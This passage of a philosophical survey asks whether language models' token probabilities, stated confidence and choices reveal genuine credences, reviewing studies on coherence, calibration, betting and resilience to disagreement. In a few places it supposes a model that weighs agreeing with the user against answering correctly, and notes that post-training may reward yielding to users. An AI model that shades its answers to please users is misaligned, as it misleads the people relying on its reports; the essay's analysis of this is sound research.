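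Even if every writer is consistent, a perfect predictor's probabilities of "Yes" for p and not-p can fail to sum to 1. Disagreement among writers isn't enough to cause this. Suppose that 60% of writers accept p and 40% reject it. If the same mix of writers answers both questions, the predictor gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 after "Is it true that p?" and 0.4 after "Is it true that not-p?". But each question may come up among a different mix of writers. If the first comes up mostly among believers, 80% of its answers might be "Yes", and if the second comes up mostly among sceptics, 70% of its answers might be "Yes". The predictor's two probabilities then sum to 1.5, which is 0.5 more than they should.

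Dragonevskiy proves a general version of this for style. If style is a clue to what an author believes, as with forums and fact-checking sites, the ideal probability of p might be 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. A gambler could sell a ticket that pays $1 if p is true at the first price, buy one at the second, and keep 60 cents. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, since the training penalty never compares the two contexts. Using style as a clue to the author isn't irrational. It becomes a fault only when users choose the style freely, because style is then no longer evidence of who is right.

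A coherent set of probabilities can still produce inconsistent beliefs. Suppose one writer ranks three players Ann, Bob, Carla from best to worst, a second ranks them Bob, Carla, Ann, and a third ranks them Carla, Ann, Bob. Two of the three rank Ann above Bob, two rank Bob above Carla, and two rank Carla above Ann. A credence of 2/3 in each of these claims is coherent, but anyone who believes every claim to which they give a credence above one half ends up with a circular ranking. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* found that models trained on artificial texts combine the texts in this way, sentence by sentence, according to the share of texts on each side. The models' beliefs were more inconsistent when the texts were more diverse or left out consequences of their own claims.

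Models can sometimes repair such inconsistencies by training on their own output. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which mean "comes before" and "comes after". They hid the relation between two names and took the token probability the model gave to each relation as its credence. After pretraining, the credences were inconsistent across sentences, even though the training texts were consistent. The models then generated texts that expressed their current beliefs and trained on them, and their credences gradually became more coherent and better aligned with the logic of the language. When Betz and Richardson introduced new evidence, models that continued the self-training updated their other credences to reflect it, roughly as Bayes'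 theorem requires. Models without self-training didn't keep a coherent set of beliefs.

This is good evidence that training on text can produce coherent numbers without a separate module that enforces logic. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because each sentence in the artificial language has only two possible relations, whereas English has many ways to express and deny a claim. Developers also don't usually train ordinary models on the models' own beliefs until those beliefs stop changing.

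Hofweber and colleagues ask whether an inconsistent chatbot is irrational or faithful to its data. Post-training for truth should make it coherent, but pretraining on contradictory text may do the opposite, and its inconsistency alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Controlling the training data solves this problem. Hase and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Hofweber, pretrained a new model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence they could set. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's internal probabilities, as opposed to anything it stated, appear to track how incoherent the text was. When Hase and colleagues used existing methods to change individual beliefs, the results fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do.

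Hofweber and colleagues take the first result as largely supporting the view that rational norms have an effect. It seems to fit the opposite view at least as well, because a model that only predicts text should also become more coherent when its training text does. Rational norms would have an observable effect of their own only if a model were more coherent than its training data required, as Betz and Richardson's models were after self-training.

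### How much incoherence can a credence survive?

A failed negation test does not by itself show that a model has no credences. People are incoherent too, and few philosophers conclude that people have no degrees of belief. But the comparison is limited, because models can be incoherent in ways that people usually are not. According to the psychological research that Li and colleagues summarise, people's probabilities for a claim and its negation usually sum to about 1, while their probabilities for three or more alternatives tend to sum to more than 1. Jev had this pattern, with an average sum of 1.14 over the three labels. Qwen's token probabilities failed the negation test, and their sum over the three labels was 0.71, an error in the opposite direction from people's.

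Contradictions in the training text might explain why a model's probabilities are inconsistent. That explanation may clear the model of irrationality, but it treats the numbers as accurate predictions of what people write, so it does little to support reading them as credences. If the inconsistency for a claim matches the inconsistency in the training text, that is a reason to think the numbers measure the text rather than the model's beliefs.

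A more useful approach is to ask how precisely the numbers let us state the model's credence. The questions about p and not-p give two estimates of the credence in p, the ratio for p and 1 minus the ratio for not-p. If these are 0.72 and 0.76, "about 0.74" is a fair description of the model. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from another, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation, so the estimates are 0.11 and 0.58. The first suggests that the model leans against the claim, and the second that it leans toward it. The estimates pointed in opposite directions for 200 of the 480 pairs, and were within 0.1 of each other for about a third. On this approach, someone could attribute a fairly definite credence to Qwen on some questions, a vague one on others, and none where the estimates point in opposite directions.

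Some large gaps may come from how the model answers rather than what it believes. If a model has a constant bias against saying yes, averaging the two estimates on the log-odds scale removes it, as it would a bias toward the first option in a list. For example, estimates of 0.11 and 0.58 for a claim give a credence of 0.29. This correction can make any one pair of estimates coherent, so it is meaningful only if the same bias fits other questions too. Qwen's gaps varied too much from item to item for a constant shift in the probabilities to explain them. Its stated probabilities also erred toward yes while its token probabilities erred toward no, so at least one of the two methods must distort whatever credences the model has.

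Passing the test isn't strong evidence of credences either, especially when the model has been trained to pass it. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest Qwen2.5 model with a penalty for inconsistency, and the median guaranteed profit on negation pairs fell from 0.24 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model became consistent without its probabilities tracking which claims were true. Some collapsed models gave every claim a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but didn't match the facts. Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers mostly prevented this, and eight of ten runs then met a preset standard for staying coherent and accurate.

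Moving a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set after it has answered makes them coherent without any training. When Dragonevskiy did this to the original model, accuracy on claims and their negations rose from 53% to 61%, so combining the two answers recovered some information that neither contained alone. The adjusted numbers pass every negation test, but their agreement comes from a short calculation outside the network.

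## Comparing token probabilities with what models say and choose

Someone who is 90% sure that Fincher directed Fight Club will say she is almost certain, accept a bet on it at reasonable odds, and want good evidence before she changes her mind. If the assent ratio measures a model's credence, it should likewise roughly agree with the confidence the model reports and help to predict what the model chooses. It might also show how easily the model will abandon an answer. A researcher can make a set of numbers coherent with a short calculation, but can't make them predict a model's behaviour that way.

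### Reported confidence

Early comparisons of reported confidence with other measures reached different conclusions. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that reported confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than reported confidence, and Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities did better for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that which measure does better can depend on where the researcher reads the token probabilities.

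They asked five open models questions from four datasets, with a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer and its stated probability fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. Their token score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so "David" at 0.8 followed by "Fincher" at 0.95 would score 0.87. The average score was 0.732 after the original prompt. After the question alone, the same answers averaged 0.149.

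The prompt also changed which answers looked more certain. The stated probability, with an AUROC of 0.702, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token score did after the bare question (0.568), but worse than the token score did after the original prompt (0.757). In eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this reversal was too large to attribute to chance. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, produced most of the change.

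A chat model given a bare question will presumably answer in a full sentence, so a two-word answer has a low probability however sure the model is. This should affect the assent ratio less, because the ratio compares two short replies to the same prompt. But the older comparisons mostly concerned open answers, and without knowing the exact prompt, it is hard to say what we can learn from them about either measure.

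Token probabilities and reported confidence can also differ because they concern different things. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two older models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translate from English into five languages. They compared the probability of each token in the translation with the model's stated confidence in it, and found little to no correlation. A translator may hesitate between "sofa" and "couch" while being certain that both are correct, which would lower the probability of each word but not her confidence in the translation. This explanation doesn't apply to a plain yes-or-no question, where hesitating between the answers means being unsure whether the proposition is true.

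*Oops, Wait* (2026) offers more support for agreement between token probabilities and reported confidence. As reasoning models worked through problems, it added up the probabilities of words associated with correct reasoning and, separately, those of words associated with incorrect reasoning. The difference between the two sums correlated strongly with the model's reported confidence. But the correlation could arise because hard questions lower both the difference and the reported confidence. A better test would compare questions of equal difficulty.

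Reported confidence isn't a reliable standard for judging token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion weights, when asked for a percentage, give nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. When Kim and Kang inserted an answer and let the model write only the probability, its stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and tended to be higher for the model's own mistakes.

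More capable models do better. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. In one test, the researchers gave a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. The researchers could calculate the correct probability from American life tables.

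When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence rose as the questions got harder. On this measure, 0 means that confidence falls in step with the chance of success, and a value near 1 means that confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest of the commercial models, scored 0.996, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.092 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. A stated confidence of 80% from Claude Haiku 3 therefore carries almost no information about how hard the question was, so a token probability that disagreed with it would not be less credible for that reason.

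### Must words match token probabilities?

Yona and colleagues (2024) criticise models whose wording doesn't match their token probabilities. According to Wagner and Abend, the study compares how decisively a model words its answer with the probability that the model generates that answer. If a model gives the same date of birth in 98 of 100 trials but always adds that it isn't sure, Yona and colleagues would call this "unnecessary hedging", because they take the model's confidence in the date to be about 0.98.

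Wagner and Abend reply that the 0.98 was not a degree of confidence, so the wording did not have to match it. Their reason is that a model that aims at accuracy gives its best guess every time.

The reply is weaker when a model states a low-probability answer without a hedge. If a question has only one right answer, the share of a model's sampled answers that are right can't exceed the probability of its most probable answer, once different wordings of the same answer are grouped together. A model that spreads its answers evenly over five dates, and states each without a hedge, is therefore wrong at least 80% of the time. Its wording misleads users whatever token probabilities represent. So Yona and colleagues' criticism is sound for bold assertions with low probability, but doubtful for cautious ones with high probability. Hofweber and colleagues are likewise right to criticize a model that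 writes "I am certain" when its assent ratio is low.

Widely scattered answers are good evidence that the model isn't confident in any of them, but a concentrated distribution could reflect either confidence or a policy of always giving the best guess. The wording of the answers can't settle which, because the dispute is about whether to trust that wording.

### A stated number as a random draw

Keeling and Street object to reported confidence for a different reason. A model that writes "75%" has drawn that number at random from several it could have written. Even if the model has a credence, the number matches it only by chance, so a single report can't directly show what the credence is. They add that more elaborate methods, such as having the model reason before it reports, don't help, because the final number is still drawn at random.

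A researcher who can see the token probabilities doesn't need to rely on one draw. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that has the model begin a confidence with "0." and reads the probability of each digit that could follow. It then averages the possible values, weighting each by its probability:

$$c = 0.05 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

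Here $P(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ after rescaling, and adding 0.05 puts each value in the middle of its range. If 7 has a probability of 0.5, 8 has 0.3 and 9 has 0.2, the expected confidence is 0.82. This expected value is the same on every run with the same preceding text, although individual reports would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

The method combines the two approaches by reading the probabilities of numeral tokens and calculating confidence from what the numerals mean. A model that puts probability 1 on "8" would get an expected confidence of 0.85 rather than 1.

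Keeling and Street allow that a series of reports might be informative. If most of a hundred reports fall between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 0.95, and they think people's reports may work in a similar way. But they think we lack an account of the mechanism that would make a credence show up in the reports. Randomness alone is a fairly weak reason to reject a measurement, since a bathroom scale that varies by half a kilogram is still useful. It matters more whether the reports vary around an underlying credence, and one way to find out is to see whether they predict other things the model does.

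### One number behind sixteen answers

The most thorough test of this kind is the experiment by Smolin and Wilder, which also gave the best reason for averaging a model's answers across prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three fields:

- In medicine, the model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details from an American health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
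- In the party game Werewolf, it reads what one player has seen of a game between language models, and the unknown is whether another player is secretly a werewolf.
- In social science, it reads a description of a survey experiment with two conditions, and the unknown is which condition gives the higher average result.

Of the 16 prompts for each case, three ask how likely the event is, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asks only for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 ask for decisions under explicit conditions. Four give a probability above which the model should act, four state how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and four offer a bet.

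Smolin and Wilder matched these conditions so that they call for the same choice. A bet that gains $r$ points if the event occurs and loses one point if it doesn't is worth accepting, for someone who wants the highest average score, when

$$p\,r - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

The thresholds are 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% for gains of 19, 9, 4 and 2 points. A model with a credence of 25% that a patient has kidney disease should therefore accept the first three bets and decline the last. It should also screen the patient at the three lower thresholds but not at 33.3%.

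Their statistical model assigns each case a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance that the language model acts depends only on $z$:

$$\ln\frac{P(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{P(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

$a_j = 1$ means that the model acts. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are fitted on other cases, and $\beta_j$ must be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. Their ratio sets the switching point, where the model is equally likely to act or not, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its behaviour changes there. For example, with $\beta_j = 4$ and a switching point of 0.2, the model would recommend screening 76% of the time at $z = 0.25$ and 4% of the time at $z = 0.1$.

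Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions in cases held out from the fitting, then did the reverse. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For highly capable models, concordance (the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly) was about 0.8 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The predictions for these models accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses.

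In a harder test, the researchers fitted the constants on two fields and two ways of posing the decision, then predicted decisions posed the third way in the third field. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, which makes it unlikely that the method had only learned patterns specific to each prompt. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

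For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses. For example, if the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the single number would give more than 0.86. For these models at least, this is a good answer to Keeling and Street's worry about random draws, because each number, though drawn at random, evidently stayed close to whatever guided the model's decisions. For weak models, a single number was a much poorer guide.

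When the prompt presented a decision as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act. Because these models' answers still rose and fell with a common number, Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that the models lack degrees of belief. They suggest that the beliefs may not take the form of probabilities. Similarly, a person who refuses a favourable bet may dislike risk rather than doubt her own estimate.

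Another test checks whether the inferred number leaves out information reflected in the model's decisions. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.20 for each of 100 patients. It recommends screening for 50 of them, of whom 15 have the disease, and no screening for the other 50, of whom 5 have it. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the decisions contain information about the patients that it lacks. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares reports and actions in this way to identify reported probabilities that could not be any rational agent's true beliefs. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar test to $z$, using a measure that would be 0.25 in this example. The measure averaged less than 0.05 for highly capable models.

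These results support the idea that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief, but they don't show that token probabilities measure it, because the models wrote every answer after reasoning about the case. The scale of $z$ also comes from the stated probabilities, since the statistical model assumes that the average stated number equals $z$. A $z$ of 0.25 therefore doesn't independently confirm that 25% is the right figure.

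A simple risk calculator would also produce much the same results. If it based every response on a score computed from a patient's age and medical history, a single number would predict all of its responses extremely well. This may not trouble interpretationists, who hold that having beliefs is a matter of being predictable in this way, but anyone who thinks beliefs need a certain kind of internal cause will want more evidence.

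A researcher could easily extend the experiment to token probabilities by asking whether each patient has kidney disease, calculating the assent ratio, and treating it as a seventeenth response. If the ratio predicted the decisions as well as the stated probability did, that would be good evidence that the two measure the same thing. If it ranked the cases well but on a distorted scale, the fitted constants would show the size of the distortion.

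### Do token probabilities predict choices?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, come closest to that experiment. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four numbered options and recorded the probability each model gave the number it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain, and checked whether the earlier probabilities predicted when a model would choose it. Using the earlier probabilities mattered because the new option could not have influenced them.

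The models abstained more often on questions where their original confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues also considered each question's difficulty, its type, and how easy it was to find relevant information about it. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of these alternatives. In a later phase, they told the models to abstain below a stated confidence level, and abstention changed with that level.

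This is evidence that token probabilities carry information relevant to a choice, but it is less clear that any assessment of confidence guides the choice. "Abstain" was just another option alongside the answers. Suppose its logit is always 2. On an easy question, the four answers have logits of 5, 0, 0 and 0. The best answer has a probability of 0.98 without the option to abstain, and the model still chooses it when that option is added. On a hard question, the logits are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The best answer then has a probability of only 0.48 without the option to abstain, and the model abstains when it can. A constant preference for abstaining could therefore produce the basic pattern even if no part of the network evaluates the answer.

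Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped to predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities. Choices therefore seem to depend on something that token probabilities only partly capture. When the researchers decoded the network's internal activity just before the answer, they found more information about confidence than in either measure. They concluded that both measures incompletely reflect a richer internal state.

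The researchers also intervened on the activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions that it answered with high confidence, subtracted the average over 25 that it answered with low confidence, and added the difference to its activity on new questions. This made the model abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more. However, they had chosen the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the intervention might have directly changed its inclination to abstain rather than how sure it was of an answer. The same result with a difference computed from questions that had no option to abstain would be better evidence that confidence was the cause.

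The experiment doesn't show that raw token probabilities have the right scale either, because Kumaran and colleagues first corrected them with a fitted temperature. The order of the probabilities is more trustworthy than their values. In earlier work on two-option questions with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, several of the same researchers needed a temperature of 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 0.94 into 0.70. Someone who used the raw figure as a credence would misjudge whether the model should accept a bet at many ordinary odds.

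Predicting a model's choice from an early probability is even harder when the model reasons before choosing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured the probability of each move at successive points in the reasoning of agents that could move up, down, left or right. On average, the preferred move changed 6.0 times before the agent settled on one. Moves to the right that agents eventually made had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, compared with only 0.14 for moves up or down, so the prompt alone evidently created a preference for moving right. These are also probabilities of actions, so they depend on the agent's goals as well as its beliefs.

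Even a stated probability can fail to predict what a model does. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models with fabricated evidence on questions that nobody could answer. Adding more material raised the rate at which a model committed to an answer by 48 percentage points, but moved its stated probability away from 50% by only about 3 points. When models committed, they reported having almost no predictive advantage in 89% of cases. They were able to use good evidence, since 12 frontier models answered nearly all of a matched set of answerable questions, almost always correctly.

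This result may differ from Smolin and Wilder's because the tasks differ. Most of their decisions came with a threshold, a penalty or a payoff, whereas here the model had to recognise without being told that it should hold back. A model could apply an explicit rule to its degree of belief well and still commit to an answer too readily when a prompt looks like a request for one. A person who says that a match is a coin toss may still name a winner when a friend presses her for a prediction. A researcher should therefore make the penalty for a wrong answer explicit before treating a choice as evidence against a credence.

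*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, had models stake fictional coins on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. The stakes clearly carried information about confidence, but converting them into credences requires an assumption about the bettor's goal. At even odds, someone who wants the highest average winnings should stake everything at any credence above 0.5. Someone who wants her money to grow as fast as possible over many bets should stake a share $2p - 1$ of it, where $p$ is her credence, which is 10% at a credence of 0.55 and 90% at 0.95. A large stake could therefore come from a credence of 0.55 or 0.95, depending on the bettor's goal.

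### Strength and resilience

Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief is harder to give up. This follows in part from the laws of probability. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true. That evidence would lower a credence of 0.99 to 0.96 and one of 0.70 to 0.37, so only the weaker belief would turn into disbelief.

But beliefs of equal strength can differ greatly in how easily they change. Ann has seen a coin land heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and Bob has seen it land heads in 700 of 1,000. If both use the observed frequency, each has a credence of 0.7 that the next toss will land heads. Then they both see the coin land tails three times in a row. Ann's credence falls to 7/13, or 0.54, while Bob's falls to 700/1,003, or 0.698.

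The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this stability under new evidence "resilience". Another philosopher, James Joyce, draws a related distinction between the balance of the evidence, which a credence reflects, and its weight, roughly how much evidence there is. Bob's evidence has the same balance as Ann's but far more weight.

A single token probability can't represent both credence and its resilience. If a model answers "Will the next toss land heads?" with an assent ratio of 0.7, that number doesn't show whether the credence rests on a lot of evidence or a little. But the model assigns probabilities after any prompt, so a researcher can add "The coin then landed tails three times" and calculate the ratio again. A fall to 0.54 would suggest that the first 0.7 rested on little evidence. Measuring resilience therefore takes at least two readings, and the result depends on the evidence the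 researcher adds.

Smolin and Wilder found that a second hidden number didn't improve their predictions. This doesn't show that models have nothing like weight of evidence, because all 16 prompts for a case contained the same information. Ann and Bob would also give identical answers to 16 questions about the next toss. Their answers would differ only after they learned something new.

### What happens when someone disagrees

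In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to disagreement. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers converted the token probabilities of the options into a calibrated confidence. The model then received advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

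With this design we can calculate how much the model should change. If its confidence in an answer is $c$, and an independent adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, its new confidence should be

$$c' = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

When the adviser is 70% accurate, a confidence of 0.8 should fall to 0.63 and a confidence of 0.6 to 0.39. The model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. If token probabilities measure strength of belief, the model should therefore keep high-probability answers when the same advice would make it change lower-probability ones.

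The models didn't follow this rule. They gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice. They were also much less likely to change an answer when it was visible to them. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the researchers replaced the earlier answer with "xx", and in 13.1% when they left it visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or was silent, the model never changed it.

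The questions and first answers were the same in both conditions, so the initial probability can't explain the difference between 32.5% and 13.1%. The visible answer also contained no new information about the city for the model. Resistance to pushback therefore depends partly on what is in the conversation, and a researcher who treats it as a direct measure of strength of belief will overestimate that strength whenever the earlier answer is visible.

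A model can also make the opposite error and react too strongly to criticism. It might yield to an objection because the objection is good evidence, or because post-training rewarded it for agreeing with people. Hiding the model's earlier answer and stating the adviser's accuracy helps to separate these causes. The researcher can then compare the actual change in confidence with the ideal one. If the model's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.45 after contrary advice from the 70% adviser, it has fallen by 0.35, about twice the ideal change of 0.17. Kumaran and colleagues calculate a ratio like this for each trial.

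A low resilience score isn't always a fault, since a belief with little evidence behind it should change easily. A change unrelated to the evidence would be a fault. *AGM-Bench*, named after a theory of how all-or-nothing beliefs should rationally change, tested seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they also dropped beliefs that the information didn't affect. After several revisions, they often kept information that the prompt had retracted. Keeping a retracted claim is a kind of firmness, but it would be odd to infer from it that the model had a very high credence in the claim.

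### An interval instead of one number

Some philosophers and statisticians represent a state of belief by a set of probabilities rather than a single probability. The lowest and highest values in the set give an interval, which can be wide when there is little evidence. In a model by the statistician Peter Walley, someone who has seen $s$ heads in $n$ tosses can have an interval from $s/(n+2)$ to $(s+2)/(n+2)$. Ann's interval for heads is then 0.58 to 0.75, while Bob's is 0.699 to 0.701. Bob's interval is narrower because he has seen more tosses, even though the single value for both is 0.7.

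*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* applies this idea to token probabilities. It fine-tunes several copies of a model on different samples of the same data, with different settings, and takes the lowest and highest probability that the copies give to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is higher than the highest probability of every alternative.

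Suppose all the copies give "Yes" a probability between 0.68 and 0.72, and "No" gets the rest. The lowest value for "Yes" (0.68) is above the highest for "No" (0.32), so the system returns only "Yes". If the copies range from 0.40 to 0.95 instead, the highest value for "No" (0.60) is above the lowest for "Yes" (0.40), so the system returns both answers. The average for "Yes" could be 0.70 in both cases, so a researcher who averaged the copies would miss the disagreement.

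On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the text the questions were about, the share of questions on which it committed fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. The intervals therefore changed with the quality of the evidence, as a measure of the weight of evidence should.

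Such an interval probably doesn't describe one model's state of belief, because each copy gives a single precise probability and the width comes from the researchers' choice of copies. Adding another copy can widen the interval but never narrow it, so a researcher who trained fifty copies would tend to find less definite beliefs than one who trained five. For a single fixed network, the interval would have to come from something else, such as the spread of assent ratios across equivalent questions. Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to report a lower and an upper probability, which needs no extra copies but depends on how well models can report their own uncertainty.

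## Whether the number measures an attitude, and whose

Two researchers might both write that a model has a credence of 0.74 that Fincher directed Fight Club. The first is describing the model's state of mind, so she could be wrong even if she has calculated the assent ratio correctly. The second uses "credence" as a name for that ratio, so only a miscalculation would make his claim wrong.

### Literal claims and labels

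Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean their statements about a language model's credences literally. These statements look like descriptions of facts, and researchers defend them with measurements, which would be odd if there were no fact to get right.

Keeling and Street also consider two ways to read the statements as shorthand. The statements might be about which token comes next, but that reading works only for claims about text, and researchers also ascribe confidence in claims about the rest of the world. Or they might be about a useful number researchers can get from a model, such as a calibrated percentage, whether or not the model has any confidence. Keeling and Street reject this second reading because many of the researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. They quote Stephanie Lin and her co-authors, who warn that a model could be calibrated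 by "simply imitating a calibrated individual". That warning makes sense only if the researchers want to measure something besides calibration.

This is convincing for research on honesty, but other researchers use the vocabulary of belief as a label. Yao, Dong and Du (2026), in *Stream of Belief*, had several copies of a model solve problems together by exchanging vectors instead of text. An ordinary model draws a token $v$ and takes that token's vector $E(v)$ as its next input. Their system skips the draw and feeds back a weighted average:

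$$z = \sum_v p(v)\,E(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the next-token probability of $v$. If "A" has a probability of 0.55, "B" 0.30 and "C" 0.15, the next input mixes the three tokens' vectors in those proportions. Yao and colleagues call $z$ a "belief token", and they call a block of 384 such vectors an agent's "belief". The network produces a belief token at every step, including steps where it is choosing between "the" and "a", so many of them aren't attitudes to any proposition.

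"Belief" here names a vector, which fits neither of the shorthand readings. The example doesn't refute Keeling and Street, who allow for exceptions, but it shows that the word alone doesn't reliably show what an author means. It helps to ask whether the author thinks the measurement could be wrong about the model. Hofweber and colleagues think it could, since they concede that the assent ratio fails for a model that lies. Yao and colleagues define $z$ as a belief token, so they can't be wrong in this way.

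### Do credences explain what models can do?

If researchers mean it literally when they say that models have credences, and models have none, then all of those statements are false. Keeling and Street think researchers are attributing the same kind of state that people have. Because a network has no biological neurons, this attribution assumes that a state counts as a credence because of what it does, such as combining with goals to produce behaviour, and that a state in a computer could do the same. This view is called functionalism.

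Keeling and Street set aside what models say about their own confidence, because a system trained to mimic human language might talk about confidence whether or not it had any. They prefer an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Their example is a model that moves through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. The model may be able to do this because it has internal states that amount to degrees of confidence about where things are, or because it has learned statistical patterns in text that are enough for the task. They conclude that credences are a plausible explanation, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

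The two explanations may be compatible, because a network could learn the patterns by forming states that track the layout. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar reply to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They answer that this describes the system's goal but not how the system achieves it, which could include tracking the truth.

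Spatial reasoning also seems a poor example for this argument, because it doesn't require *degrees* of belief. A model that was certain of the whole layout could describe it perfectly well. Smolin and Wilder's experiment is better evidence, because it offered bets on the same event at several odds. A model that either believed or disbelieved that a patient had kidney disease would accept all the bets or none. Capable models instead accepted or declined depending on the odds. That makes graded states a better explanation than they were in 2024, whether or not token probabilities measure them.

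### What theories of belief require of the number

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), which requires the predictions to be good enough. Daniel Dennett, one of the view's originators, pointed out that we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. David Lewis, also an originator, thought that an interpreter should ascribe to the system even the mistakes she would have made with the same evidence and training.

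For an interpretationist, the assent ratio describes only one action, answering a question, which she must interpret alongside everything else the model does. Answering "Yes" may follow the kind of curve that Smolin and Wilder fitted to other decisions, in which the log-odds of acting are $\alpha$ plus $\beta$ times the log-odds of the degree of belief. The assent ratio then equals the degree of belief at every level only if $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0 but $\beta$ is 4, a ratio of 0.74 corresponds to a degree of belief of 0.57.

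A model's desires can also affect its answer. Suppose a model acts as if a correct answer were worth 1 point and agreeing with the user were worth half a point, and the user thinks that Fincher directed the film. If the model's credence that he did is $c$, saying "Yes" is worth $c + 0.5$ and saying "No" is worth $1 - c$, so it should say "Yes" whenever $c$ is above 0.25. Even if it always said "Yes", that would show only that its credence is above 0.25. On this view, the token probability is evidence of a credence, but only weak evidence until other choices reveal the model's desires.

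A dispositional account identifies a belief with a set of tendencies, such as saying yes when asked, relying on the claim when making plans, and objecting when someone denies it. It doesn't require the believer to be rational overall. The assent ratio has a better standing here than under interpretationism because a tendency to say yes is part of believing, though only one part. If a model has a ratio of 0.95 for the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club, but always omits the film when asked for a complete list of his work, a dispositionalist would say that it has part of the belief. Unless the other tendencies were equally strong, the model's credence would not be 0.95 or any other exact number.

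On representational accounts, believing something requires an internal state that represents it and guides what the system does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) survey four theories of representation and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. Roughly, a state can represent a fact by carrying information about it, having the right causal connection to it, belonging to a structure that mirrors the world, or having the function of tracking it.

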